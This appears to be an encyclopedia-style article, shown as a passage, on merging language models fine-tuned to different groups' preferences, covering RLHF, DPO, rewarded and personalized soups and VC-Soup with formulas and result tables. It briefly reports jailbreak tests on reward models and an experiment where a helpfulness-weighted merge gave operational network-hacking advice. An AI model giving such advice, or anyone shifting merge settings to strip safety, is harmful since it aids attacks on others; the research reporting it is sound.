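# Merging models aligned to different groups' values

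## Why one averaged model fits few people, and what merging weights means

Merging models aligned to different groups' values is a proposal for building one AI language model that can serve people who disagree with each other. Developers train several copies of one starting model, each on the preferences of a different group, culture or person. They then average or add the copies' internal numbers to produce one model of the same size. The proposal is meant to address a weakness in ordinary chatbot training, which pools everyone's preferences from the start and keeps no record of who wanted what.

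A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The numbers that define the function are its weights, and even a small current model has about a billion of them. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights, usually with far less data than the original training used. Researchers call the model a policy when they think of it as a probability distribution over whole answers to a prompt.

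### How many judgments become one score

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on good sample answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, people mark the one they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score that predicts these choices. The standard assumption about the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

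$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any gap in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%. In the last phase, reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its answers score highly. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting from the reference model, the copy from which training started.

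Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution: the ideal policy takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Turn the equation round, and an answer's score equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt compete, so the policy can do the reward model's job, and training minimizes

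$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the recorded pairs, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and more stable training.

Neither formula includes a variable for the person who made the choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context and gives the example of a chatbot for college applicants. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content. Suppose that these customers make up 80% of the total and lose one point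 of satisfaction whenever the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain ten (the points are invented). Mentioning the grant then raises average satisfaction by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But the company collects only each person's choice, not how much it matters to them. The choices split 80 to 20 against the grant, so the reward model learns to score leaving it out 1.39 higher than mentioning it.

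With more than two answers, the result no longer simply follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so it averages 0.6. Answer B wins only 40% against A but every comparison with C, so it averages 0.7. Training favours B, although a clear majority puts A first. The 60 could make A win by falsely ranking B last, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive to misreport.

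B is arguably the better compromise, but nobody chose the rule that selects it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that the same applies to direct methods such as DPO, because every objective of this kind implies some collective decision rule, whether or not its designers had one in mind. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) offers a proof that a single reward model cannot align a language model with diverse preferences, and illustrates it with a majority whose preferences completely override the minority's. That fits the Pell Grant case, but the Borda result qualifies the claim. With three or more answers, a minority can still change the result, as the forty do above, though only through the order in which they rank the answers.

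Hidden context can be the standard a rater applies as well as the rater's identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% for the model trained on both. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 68.2% for the combined model and 72.6% for the helpfulness model. These figures concern two qualities of answers rather than social groups, but they show that when two conflicting standards were pooled, the combined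 model followed neither reliably.

### What raters from different groups teach a model

The closest evidence on people who differ comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), presented at AAAI-26. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five answers that an unfiltered model had written to prompts about gender. They rated every answer on five dimensions: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias. This produced 27,375 ratings. About three people saw each prompt–answer pair, and they disagreed on 85.3% of the pairs.

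Some of the disagreement was between demographic and political groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'. (The paper's text describes these results as answers rated "18% less toxic" and so on, but its regression tables show odds ratios.) Country had no significant effect on any of the five dimensions, which is a reason to be cautious about using nationality as a stand-in for values.

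Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings on each side. They did this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion weights and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant but small. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times the gap between women's and men's models.

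So a group's feedback does change a model, but these results don't show whether the changed model suits the group better. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same fixed definitions of toxicity and emotional awareness, and nobody asked the conservatives which model they preferred. Members of each group also disagreed with one another, so a model trained on "conservative" ratings is itself an average over conservatives with different views. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group.

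The same study compared four ways of handling disagreement among raters before training. Keeping every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings of each pair by 0.229, taking the majority's rating by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous pairs by 0.039. The last result was partly due to lack of data, since unanimity is rare. Lack of data doesn't explain the weaker result for majority voting, because averaging also leaves one rating per pair and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting seems to discard useful information about how bad an answer is.

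A model trained on toxicity ratings alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, while a model trained on both toxicity and emotional awareness lowered it by only 0.159 and did not significantly improve emotional awareness. Training separate models and then merging them might avoid this problem. Ali and colleagues trained separate models but did not merge them, so their data don't show whether this works.

### Deltas, adapters and the merge formula

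To merge models, developers first work out what each one learned. The delta of a fine-tuned model is its weights minus the weights of the reference model, taken number by number. Writing θ_ref for the weights of the reference model and δ_i for the delta of model i, a merge is

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \delta_i$$

The merge coefficient λ_i sets how much model i contributes to the merged model. When the coefficients add up to one, the formula gives a weighted average of the fine-tuned models, which researchers call a soup. Two invented models with three weights each illustrate the arithmetic.

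| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| Delta of A | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Delta of B | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Merge, λ_A = 0.5 and λ_B = 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Merge, λ_A = 0.8 and λ_B = 0.2 | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.76 |

The two deltas for the third weight have opposite signs and cancel in the even merge, which leaves the reference value of 1.00, as if neither group had trained the model. Disagreement can disappear here as it does in pooled ratings, but the deltas still exist, so a developer can choose other coefficients later without retraining. Whether behaviour changes as smoothly as the weights do is an empirical question, and the case for expecting it to rests on a property called linear mode connectivity.

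Storing a full copy of a large model for every group would take a lot of space. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a compact way to store a delta. The method freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside a weight matrix W₀, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. The product BA is the delta, and the pair is called a LoRA adapter. In OpenAI's GPT-3, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while the two thin matrices hold 98,304 when r = 4. Across GPT-3, with adapters on only some of the matrices, the file for one adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including one shared copy of the original model, instead of 35 terabytes.

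Ali and colleagues trained all their models this way. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, treat mixing several adapters as its own line of research, though the aim is to generalise across tasks, not to reconcile values. An adapter's delta is the product BA, so averaging two models' B matrices and A matrices separately does not average their deltas. Half the terms in the resulting product pair one model's B with the other model's A, a combination that nobody trained.

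### Judging a merge, and knowing what went into it

A model merged to serve two groups has a score for each, so there may be no single best model. The usual standard is the Pareto front, the set of models for which nobody can raise one score without lowering the other. In this invented example, each group rates four models out of ten.

| Model | Group 1's rating | Group 2's rating | On the Pareto front? |
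|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on group 1 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| Trained on group 2 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Even merge of the two | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 5 | 5 | No |

The pooled model is not on the front because both groups rate the merge higher. Among the other three, any switch that raises one group's rating lowers the other's, and the front doesn't show which model to pick. Whether a model is on the front also depends on which others it is compared with, so a new model rated 7 and 7 would push the merge off. A bad merge could just as easily have been rated 4 and 4, which would have put the pooled model on the front instead.

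In the table, the two scores belong to two groups of people, but in many experiments they do not. Some researchers merge models trained for qualities of answers, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty or brevity. One person can want all of these at once, and an answer halfway between long and short is fine. Values held by groups or cultures are harder to merge, because two groups can give contradictory answers to the same question, and the halfway point may be a view that neither holds. Individual tastes in tone, length or formality seldom need reconciling, since each user can have a separate setting, but the difficulty is fitting millions of users. Much of the evidence on merging concerns qualities, and applying it to groups requires an extra assumption. Even the study by Ali and colleagues is a mixed case, because it used groups of people as raters but measured toxicity and emotional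 awareness.

Researchers have taken four main positions on the proposal. Some would train one model per preference, then merge them freely with coefficients that the user or developer chooses on request. Others accept merging but expect the models' weight changes to conflict, and want to remove or repair the conflict in the training data, in the weights, or after the merge. A third group would combine the models' outputs instead of their weights. A fourth objects to averaging itself and would replace it with an explicit fairness rule, such as one that protects the worst-off group or one modelled on bargaining. They disagree most about whether a merged model behaves like a principled compromise or like an inconsistent average that ranks values differently from one prompt to the next. They also disagree about whether results for helpful and harmless answers hold for cultures and languages,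 whether individual users are better off with their own adapters, and which kind of pluralism, if any, a single merged model can provide.

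## The case for merging: train one model per preference and mix on request

Two papers make the case for merging freely. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) start from the premise that "a single model cannot be aligned with everyone's preferences" and conclude that developers should offer a continuous range of merged models, with one selected to match each user's preferences. Later that year, in *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to how a chatbot answers and had both people and GPT-4 judge the results.

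### The recipe and what it saves

The older way to serve several preferences is to mix the rewards. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, developers choose a weighting, such as 70% for the completeness of a summary and 30% for its accuracy, and train a model on the weighted sum of the two scores. Each training run serves one weighting. Since a small change in preferences can call for a quite different model, Rame and colleagues argue that developers would need a separate run for every point on a fine grid of weightings. In steps of 10%, the grid has 11 points for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

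Rewarded soups need only as many runs as there are rewards. The recipe has three phases:

1. In the training phase, developers make N copies of the reference model and use reinforcement learning to fine-tune each copy on one reward.
2. In the selection phase, they form mixes of the N sets of weights, with merge coefficients that are never negative and add up to one. They try a sample of these mixes on validation prompts and keep the one that scores best by the user's standard.
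3. In the inference phase, the selected mix answers the user's prompts. It is no larger or slower than any one of its ingredients.

The second phase requires only generating and scoring answers, with no further training. To add a preference, a developer trains one more copy. The training runs don't have to exchange data, which would suit organisations that hold private feedback.

To measure how many training runs merging saves, Rame and colleagues assumed users were spread evenly over all possible weightings of two rewards. For each user, they compared the best soup with the best of M models trained on mixed rewards. The soups needed only two training runs, while M had to be much larger than two before the mixed-reward models performed as well.

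### Two hypotheses and a lemma

Averaging the weights might produce a bad model, because a model's behaviour is a highly non-linear function of its weights, and saving compute on training would then be of little use. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses that must hold for their method to work.

Write R_k(θ) for the average score on reward k of a model with weights θ. Working Hypothesis 1 is linear mode connectivity. For every reward and every choice of coefficients,

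$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

Earlier researchers had defined the property for a single measure, such as accuracy, in supervised learning. Rame and colleagues extended it to several rewards at once. In the previous section's invented ratings, the model trained on group 1 got a 9 from group 1 and a 3 from group 2, and the model trained on group 2 got a 2 and an 8. To have the property, an even merge must get at least the average of the two models' ratings from each group, which is 5.5 in both cases.

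This is a modest bar, because a developer could reach it without merging anything, by keeping both models and choosing one at random to answer each prompt. Hypothesis 1 amounts to the claim that a merged model does at least as well as this random choice, on average over the prompts.

The main reason to expect this is that the models start from the same pre-trained weights. Two networks trained from scratch can learn the same skill with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them blends unrelated parts. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so the copies' units still correspond. As long as the weights stay close, averaging them gives nearly the same result as averaging the models' predictions. Rame and colleagues tried both on image captions. Averaging predictions worked better, but it doubles the computation needed to run the model. Longer training might move the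 copies' weights too far apart, but the property still held after doubling the number of training steps on news summaries and captions.

Working Hypothesis 2 concerns the whole range of soups:

$$\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\} \ \text{ is a Pareto coverage set of } R_1, \dots, R_N$$

A Pareto coverage set contains at least one model for each combination of scores on the Pareto front. Hypothesis 2 is therefore that no attainable model beats the soups, which is a much stronger claim than Hypothesis 1. If some other method produced a model rated 7 and 7 in the example, and no soup matched it, the even merge would still satisfy Hypothesis 1, but Hypothesis 2 would be false. Nobody knows the true front for a real language model, so Rame and colleagues compare soups with models trained on mixed rewards, holding the starting model, data and algorithm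 fixed. They prove approximate versions of both hypotheses only for a simplified class of rewards.

From Hypothesis 2 they derive a guarantee for individual users. Lemma 1 assumes that a user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the rewards,

$$\hat{R} = \sum_i \hat{\mu}_i R_i$$

and concludes that some soup is optimal for that user. The proof is short. Take the model that is best for the user, and suppose that it is not on the Pareto front. Then another model scores higher on some reward without scoring lower on any, which gives it a higher weighted sum and contradicts the assumption that the first model was best. The best model must therefore be on the front, and by Hypothesis 2 some soup has exactly its scores.

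The lemma guarantees that suitable coefficients exist but doesn't show how to find them. A user who wants a 70–30 balance between two rewards may need a soup with quite different proportions. In their captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that setting the coefficients equal to the user's weights came close to the optimum. The lemma also doesn't cover users whose preferences are not a weighted sum of rewards, such as a reader who rejects every summary that contains a factual error, however complete it is. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums cannot represent all human preferences.

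### How close the soups came

For their language experiments, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, with LoRA adapters. Two of the tasks were to write one-sentence summaries. One reward model scored how complete a summary was, and a second scored whether it was faithful to the facts. To compare whole fronts they used hypervolume, here the area between a front and an ideal point, so that lower is better. (Many other researchers measure from a bad point instead, so that higher is better.)

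On Reuters news, the soups' hypervolume was 0.367, compared with 0.340 for multi-objective training. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, the soups scored 1.176 and multi-objective training scored 1.186. The soups were thus about 8% better on Reuters and about 1% worse on TL;DR, and they needed two training runs instead of one per weighting. Their fronts also rose above the straight line between the two ingredients, as Hypothesis 1 requires, and the merged models still wrote fluent text.

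Few readers would want a summary to be less complete or less accurate. The other language tasks, which included answering technical questions from Stack Exchange and acting as a general assistant, were even further from a disagreement between people. Their reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in architecture and training procedure. Rame and colleagues also averaged four models trained on such rewards for the assistant task. That result supports the claim that a soup can combine more than two models, but these four did not represent different outlooks.

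Soups did better when the rewards conflicted less. In an image-generation experiment with two reward models that both scored visual appeal, soups beat multi-objective training. Mixing in 10% or 20% of the model trained on the second reward even raised the first model's score on its own reward. Results got worse when Rame and colleagues included a reward that was inversely correlated with image quality. In captioning, where the rewards were standard measures of overlap with human-written captions, soups tied with multi-objective training on one pair of measures, at a hypervolume of 0.140 each. They lost when one of the two measures was METEOR, which had worsened the other scores when models were optimised for it.

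Rame and colleagues concede that soups will probably do worse when rewards are fully antagonistic, because training on such rewards pulls the copies' weights further apart. This matters little for summaries and captions, but it is a serious concern for groups with opposed values, since their rewards may be antagonistic on the questions that made separate models seem necessary.

### Six preferences about manner

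Jang and colleagues noted that the earlier work had mostly used reward models trained on the same data, and they tested rewards that conflict. They started from Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, and defined six preferences in three opposed pairs.

| Dimension | First preference | Opposed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A child in elementary school can easily understand the answer | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
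| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and funny | Unfriendly |

A simulated user picks one preference from each row, which gives eight combinations. Tulu-30B, a larger model, wrote candidate answers to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4, in place of human annotators, chose the answer that better fitted a given preference. Jang and colleagues used these choices to train reward models and then one policy for each of the six preferences. To serve a user, they merged the three policies that matched the user's choices.

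The main alternative to merging was prompted multi-objective training, which trained a single model on all eight combinations of preferences, with the user's three preferences written into the prompt. Another, multitask fine-tuning, trained one model to imitate the answers that GPT-4 had selected for each preference.

The test used 50 open-ended prompts, with GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers as judges. For each pair of answers, the judge named a winner or a tie on each of the user's three preferences, and the answer that won on more preferences won the comparison. The win rates below are averages over the five opponents, excluding ties.

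| Method | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge (%) | Win rate, human raters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B without further training | 44.04 | 42.36 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57 | 46.71 |
| Preferences in the prompt, no further training | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Multitask fine-tuning | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| Prompted multi-objective training | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| Personalized soups | 55.23 | 55.29 |

GPT-4 and the human raters both preferred the soups to ordinary RLHF, but they disagreed about the best method. Head to head against prompted multi-objective training, the soups won 53.04% of the decided comparisons according to GPT-4 and only 43.79% according to people. The human figure comes from 67 wins, 86 losses and 87 ties. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven, so the data don't establish that people prefer the rival. GPT-4's narrower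 margin in the other direction is weaker evidence still. (Several of the human win rates in the paper's main table do not match the counts in its appendix. Averages recomputed from the counts are 57.2% for prompted multi-objective training and 54.2% for the soups, which leaves the order unchanged.)

Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test prompts to decide which version of each policy to keep, which probably favors the trained models over the untrained ones. The judges considered only the style of the answers, so a false answer could still win. One merged model, set to be elementary, concise and sassy, said that a banana is neither a fruit nor a herb, and an answer like that can win on all three preferences. When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead, ordinary RLHF came first and the merged models did about as well as the original Tulu-7B.

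A user could ask for simple, concise and friendly answers, but the experiment never merged models trained for opposing preferences, such as the model for schoolchildren with the model for PhD students, or the friendly model with the unfriendly one. The experiment is therefore evidence that merging can combine several wishes of one person. It did not test whether merging can produce a single model for two groups that disagree, which would require averaging opposing models.

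### Linear and exponential cost

Much of Jang and colleagues' case for merging is that it scales to many preferences. If each of d dimensions has two options, users can ask for 2^d combinations, while developers need to train only 2d models. For three dimensions, that is six models instead of eight, only two fewer, but for ten dimensions it is 20 models instead of 1,024.

Jang and colleagues tested this by adding two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which doubled the number of combinations to 16. They trained two new policies for the soups, but had to retrain the prompted multi-objective model on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the soups then won 59.06% of the decided comparisons, a clearer lead than before. Human raters had reversed GPT-4's result on the original eight combinations, so they would need to confirm this lead too.

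The exponential figure counts the combinations of preferences that the rival model is trained on. Prompted multi-objective training produces one model however many combinations there are. Jang and colleagues assume that this model has to be trained on every combination, but a language model can often follow a combination of instructions that was not in its training data. If a sample of the combinations were enough, much of the soups' advantage would disappear. Rame and colleagues' comparison does not depend on this assumption, because their version of multi-objective training needs a separate run for every weighting.

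### Who chooses the trade-off

Besides costing less, merging makes the trade-off between preferences easier to see and change. When developers pool preferences, engineers decide how much each should count before they know who will use the model, and users cannot see or change that decision. Rame and colleagues borrow the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for models that reflect a small number of paid raters, mostly in the United States. In a soup, someone sets the trade-off after training by choosing a short list of numbers, and can revise it later. Rame and colleagues write that "letting the users decide would make the process more transparent", and they expect under-represented groups to benefit. Jang and colleagues also want to give users control and make room for rare preferences.

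Their experiments hardly test this argument, because all six preferences in *Personalized Soups* concern the manner of an answer rather than a contested value. People seldom object when someone else gets short or friendly answers, but they may well object to what another group's model tells its users about abortion or the role of women. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes early work on personalisation, including Jang and colleagues', as defining preferences along "a few simplistic axes".

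Developers also keep more power than the argument from open choice suggests, because they still decide which rewards to train on and whose feedback to collect. Users can choose the balance between preferences the developer has already recognised, but no choice of coefficients will give them something outside that list.

Letting users choose freely can do harm when their choices affect other people. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate soup that users can shift between helpfulness and safety, and asked it how to hack a computer network. The model gave operational advice when all the weight was on helpfulness, refused and pointed to legitimate resources when the weights were equal, and simply refused when all the weight was on safety. Kong and colleagues warn that anyone who holds the ingredients could obtain a less safe setting with little effort.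 Rame and colleagues worry more about polarisation, since personalised models may reinforce their users' biases, and they accept the case for personalisation within bounds. But somebody has to set those bounds for everyone in advance, which is the kind of collective decision that open choice was meant to avoid.

The argument is weaker still when one merged model serves a whole group, such as all the pupils in a school system. People can inspect its coefficients and easily revise them, which is an advantage over pooled training. But everyone still gets the same setting, including those who would have chosen another.

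### Plain soups as a baseline in 2026

The two 2023 papers used models with seven billion weights and compared soups with the methods of the time. By 2026, plain soups had become a baseline for newer methods.

Kong and colleagues tested plain soups on LLaMA-2-7B with three sets of qualities: helpfulness and safety; harmlessness, helpfulness and humour; and three measures of a good summary. Their own method replaces the fixed coefficients with a small network that sets new ones at each layer, depending on the text being processed. It did better than plain soups on all three tasks. On helpfulness and safety, plain soups came second among the methods a user can adjust without retraining, ahead of one that mixes the models' outputs and another that learns which ingredient model to use. Kong and colleagues ran only their own method and the plain soups more than once, so the order of the others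 is less certain. Training a separate model for every weighting still gave the highest average utility on the assistant task.

They also found that setting the coefficients equal to the user's stated weights loses more utility than the 2023 captioning experiment had suggested. This rule fell short of the best available coefficients by up to 24.7% of the attainable utility, with the largest loss on summaries. One reason they give is that safe and risky prompts call for different coefficients even when the user's preferences stay the same.

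*Swiss-Knife* (2026) compares its new method for steering a model as it writes with model soups on quality, safety and honesty. Five of seven soup settings landed on the Pareto front, compared with four for the new method. But the soups were unevenly spread along it, with a spacing score of 0.0865 compared with 0.0024 for the new method (lower means more even gaps). A user who moves a coefficient in equal steps may therefore see almost no change and then a jump. The difference between the scores probably exaggerates the problem, because the new method's results varied by less than 0.045 on each measure across the seven settings, and points that close together have small gaps however they are arranged.

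Other criticism concerns how developers choose the mix. *Spectral Souping* (2026) uses Jang and colleagues' method as a baseline and calls that method's mixing step a "heuristic weighted average". In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared equal-weight soups with soups whose coefficients were fitted to each simulated user from 100 of that user's choices. They used 29 ingredients for summaries of radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for short stories, each trained on a different measure of quality. The fitted soups won 91.7% of the decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for captions and 64.3% for stories.

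The users in this test were language models that Shen and colleagues had given written descriptions of a reader's tastes, so the figures again measure qualities of answers, not the values of groups. They are evidence against settling for an even mix, the obvious choice when one model has to serve everybody at once, but not against the recipe of Rame and colleagues, because a fitted soup is a rewarded soup with a better selection phase.

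## The case for removing or repairing conflict around the merge

Better coefficients can only find the best mix of a given set of value-specific models. A second group of researchers thinks the problem starts in the models themselves. Separate training can push the same weight in opposite directions, and averaging then cancels part of what each model learned, as it did for the third weight in the opening section's example. They call this damage "interference". They either reduce the conflict in the training data or the weights before merging, or train the merged model further to repair the damage. Almost all their experiments concern qualities of answers, such as helpfulness and honesty, rather than groups' values.

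### Training only on examples that the values agree on

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, attribute the conflict to the training data. In a helpfulness dataset, the chosen answer in each pair is the more helpful one, but it may also be the more harmful. A model trained on many pairs like this becomes more helpful partly by becoming less safe, and a model trained for harmlessness can likewise become less helpful. Xu and colleagues found that in a substantial fraction of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000, the more helpful answer was not the more harmless one.

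Their remedy is to keep only the pairs on which the values agree. A reward model for each value scores both answers, and the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that reward model's scores puts the gaps on a common scale. With n values, the gaps form a vector g = (g₁, …, gₙ), and the pair's consistency score is the cosine of the angle between g and the all-ones vector (1, …, 1), which stands for an equal gain on every value:

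$$VC = \frac{\sum_j g_j}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}}$$

For a pair with gaps of 1 on helpfulness and −0.5 on harmlessness, the sum is 0.5 and the denominator is √2 × √1.25 = 1.58, so the score is 0.32. The table gives scores for other invented pairs.

| Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Consistency score | Kept at a threshold of 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.74 | Yes |
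| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.32 | No |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.32 | No |

With two values, a threshold of 0.7 removes almost every pair on which they disagree. The same threshold is stricter with more values. A pair that matters to only one value scores 1/√n, where n is the number of values. That is 0.71 for two values but 0.58 for three, so with three the filter would drop the pair even though the values don't conflict on it.

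After filtering, Xu and colleagues used DPO to train one model per value and merged the models with coefficients that add up to one, as in a rewarded soup. They tested this on LLaMA-2-7B, using helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the values. Reward models scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.269 | −0.518 | −3.242 | −1.343 |
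| Helpfulness model | 2.371 | −2.555 | −6.533 | −2.238 |
| Harmlessness model | −1.619 | 1.115 | −14.386 | −4.963 |
| Honesty model | 1.457 | −0.851 | 3.797 | 1.465 |
| Plain soup | 1.277 | −1.381 | 0.678 | 0.191 |
| One model trained on all three losses | 1.776 | 0.455 | 2.038 | 1.423 |
| VC-Soup | 2.617 | 0.106 | 4.439 | 2.387 |

VC-Soup beat the plain soup on all three values. Honesty has too much weight in the averages because its scores vary most, and it accounts for 57% of the difference between the two soups. But GPT-4, used as a separate judge, also preferred VC-Soup's answers to those of every rival method in the two-value experiments.

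The plain soup's harmlessness score of −1.381 may come from a sound merge weighted towards the helpfulness model, although it looks like a failure of linear mode connectivity. The three merged models average −0.76 on harmlessness, and an even merge should do at least as well. However, Xu and colleagues say only that they sampled coefficients between 0 and 1, and they don't state which ones produced this row. If the soup was an even merge, it fell short on harmlessness but far exceeded the models' averages on helpfulness (0.74) and honesty (−5.71). If the coefficients were 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.24 for harmlessness and 0.16 for honesty, the weighted averages would be 1.267, −1.402 and −6.765, and the soup would beat all three.

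A smaller experiment with two values separates the effect of filtering from the effect of merging.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, all pairs | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Harmlessness model, all pairs | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Merge of these two | 1.624 | −0.010 |
| Helpfulness model, filtered pairs | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Harmlessness model, filtered pairs | 1.248 | 0.710 |
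| Merge of the filtered models (VC-Soup) | 2.199 | 0.568 |

The filtered helpfulness model alone beats the plain merge on both values, so most of the improvement comes from better training data, and merging adds less. The plain merge still beat both the reference model and the average scores of the two models it combines, which are 0.376 for helpfulness and −0.720 for harmlessness. These results are at odds with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that naive merging cannot balance conflicting values.

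Their explanation of why filtered models merge well is that their weights lie closer together. For two models with deltas δ₁ and δ₂, they derive an upper limit on the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) of the merged model:

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{merge}) \le \lambda \mathcal{L}_1 + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\,C\,\lVert \delta_1 - \delta_2 \rVert^2$$

C is the greatest curvature of the loss, and the last term is the most by which the merged model's loss can exceed the average loss of the two original models. Halving the distance between the models cuts that term to a quarter. This worst case arises only if the loss curves downward between the models, like the top of a hill. If it curves upward, like a bowl, the merged model does better than the average, and a greater distance increases its advantage. The bound is compatible with the explanation but doesn't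 establish it.

The filtered models' deltas were closer together and pointed in more similar directions than the unfiltered models' deltas. But filtering also shrinks the dataset, and less training usually moves the weights less, so the deltas may be closer partly for that reason. Xu and colleagues report no comparison with models trained on an equally small random sample, which would show how much of the closeness is due to agreement between the values.

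### What the filter throws away

VC-Soup makes the models agree by discarding the examples on which the values conflict. That may be acceptable when one person wants answers that are both helpful and harmless. But if the two datasets came from different groups, the discarded pairs would be the contested questions, which are the reason for training separate models. Suppose two groups compare 1,000 pairs of answers and agree on 700. Under a strict filter, both models are trained only on those 700. Users will still ask the merged model about contested subjects, and its answers will depend on the reference model and on whatever carries over from the uncontested examples. Neither group chose the position those answers will reflect.

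The results show the loss of range. Xu and colleagues report that the Pareto front moves outward as the threshold rises but also becomes shorter, and they acknowledge that a high threshold may sacrifice some diversity. In the two-value experiment, the unfiltered models were 3.99 points apart on helpfulness and 3.67 apart on harmlessness, while the filtered models were 0.85 and 0.59 apart. A user who puts all the weight on harmlessness gets a score of 0.710 with the filtered models, compared with 1.115 with the unfiltered ones.

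A defender of filtering can reply that much of the lost range had little value, since the same user gives up 0.405 points of harmlessness and gains 2.867 points of helpfulness. This is a good reply when the values being traded are qualities of answers, because few people would give up that much helpfulness for the last bit of harmlessness.

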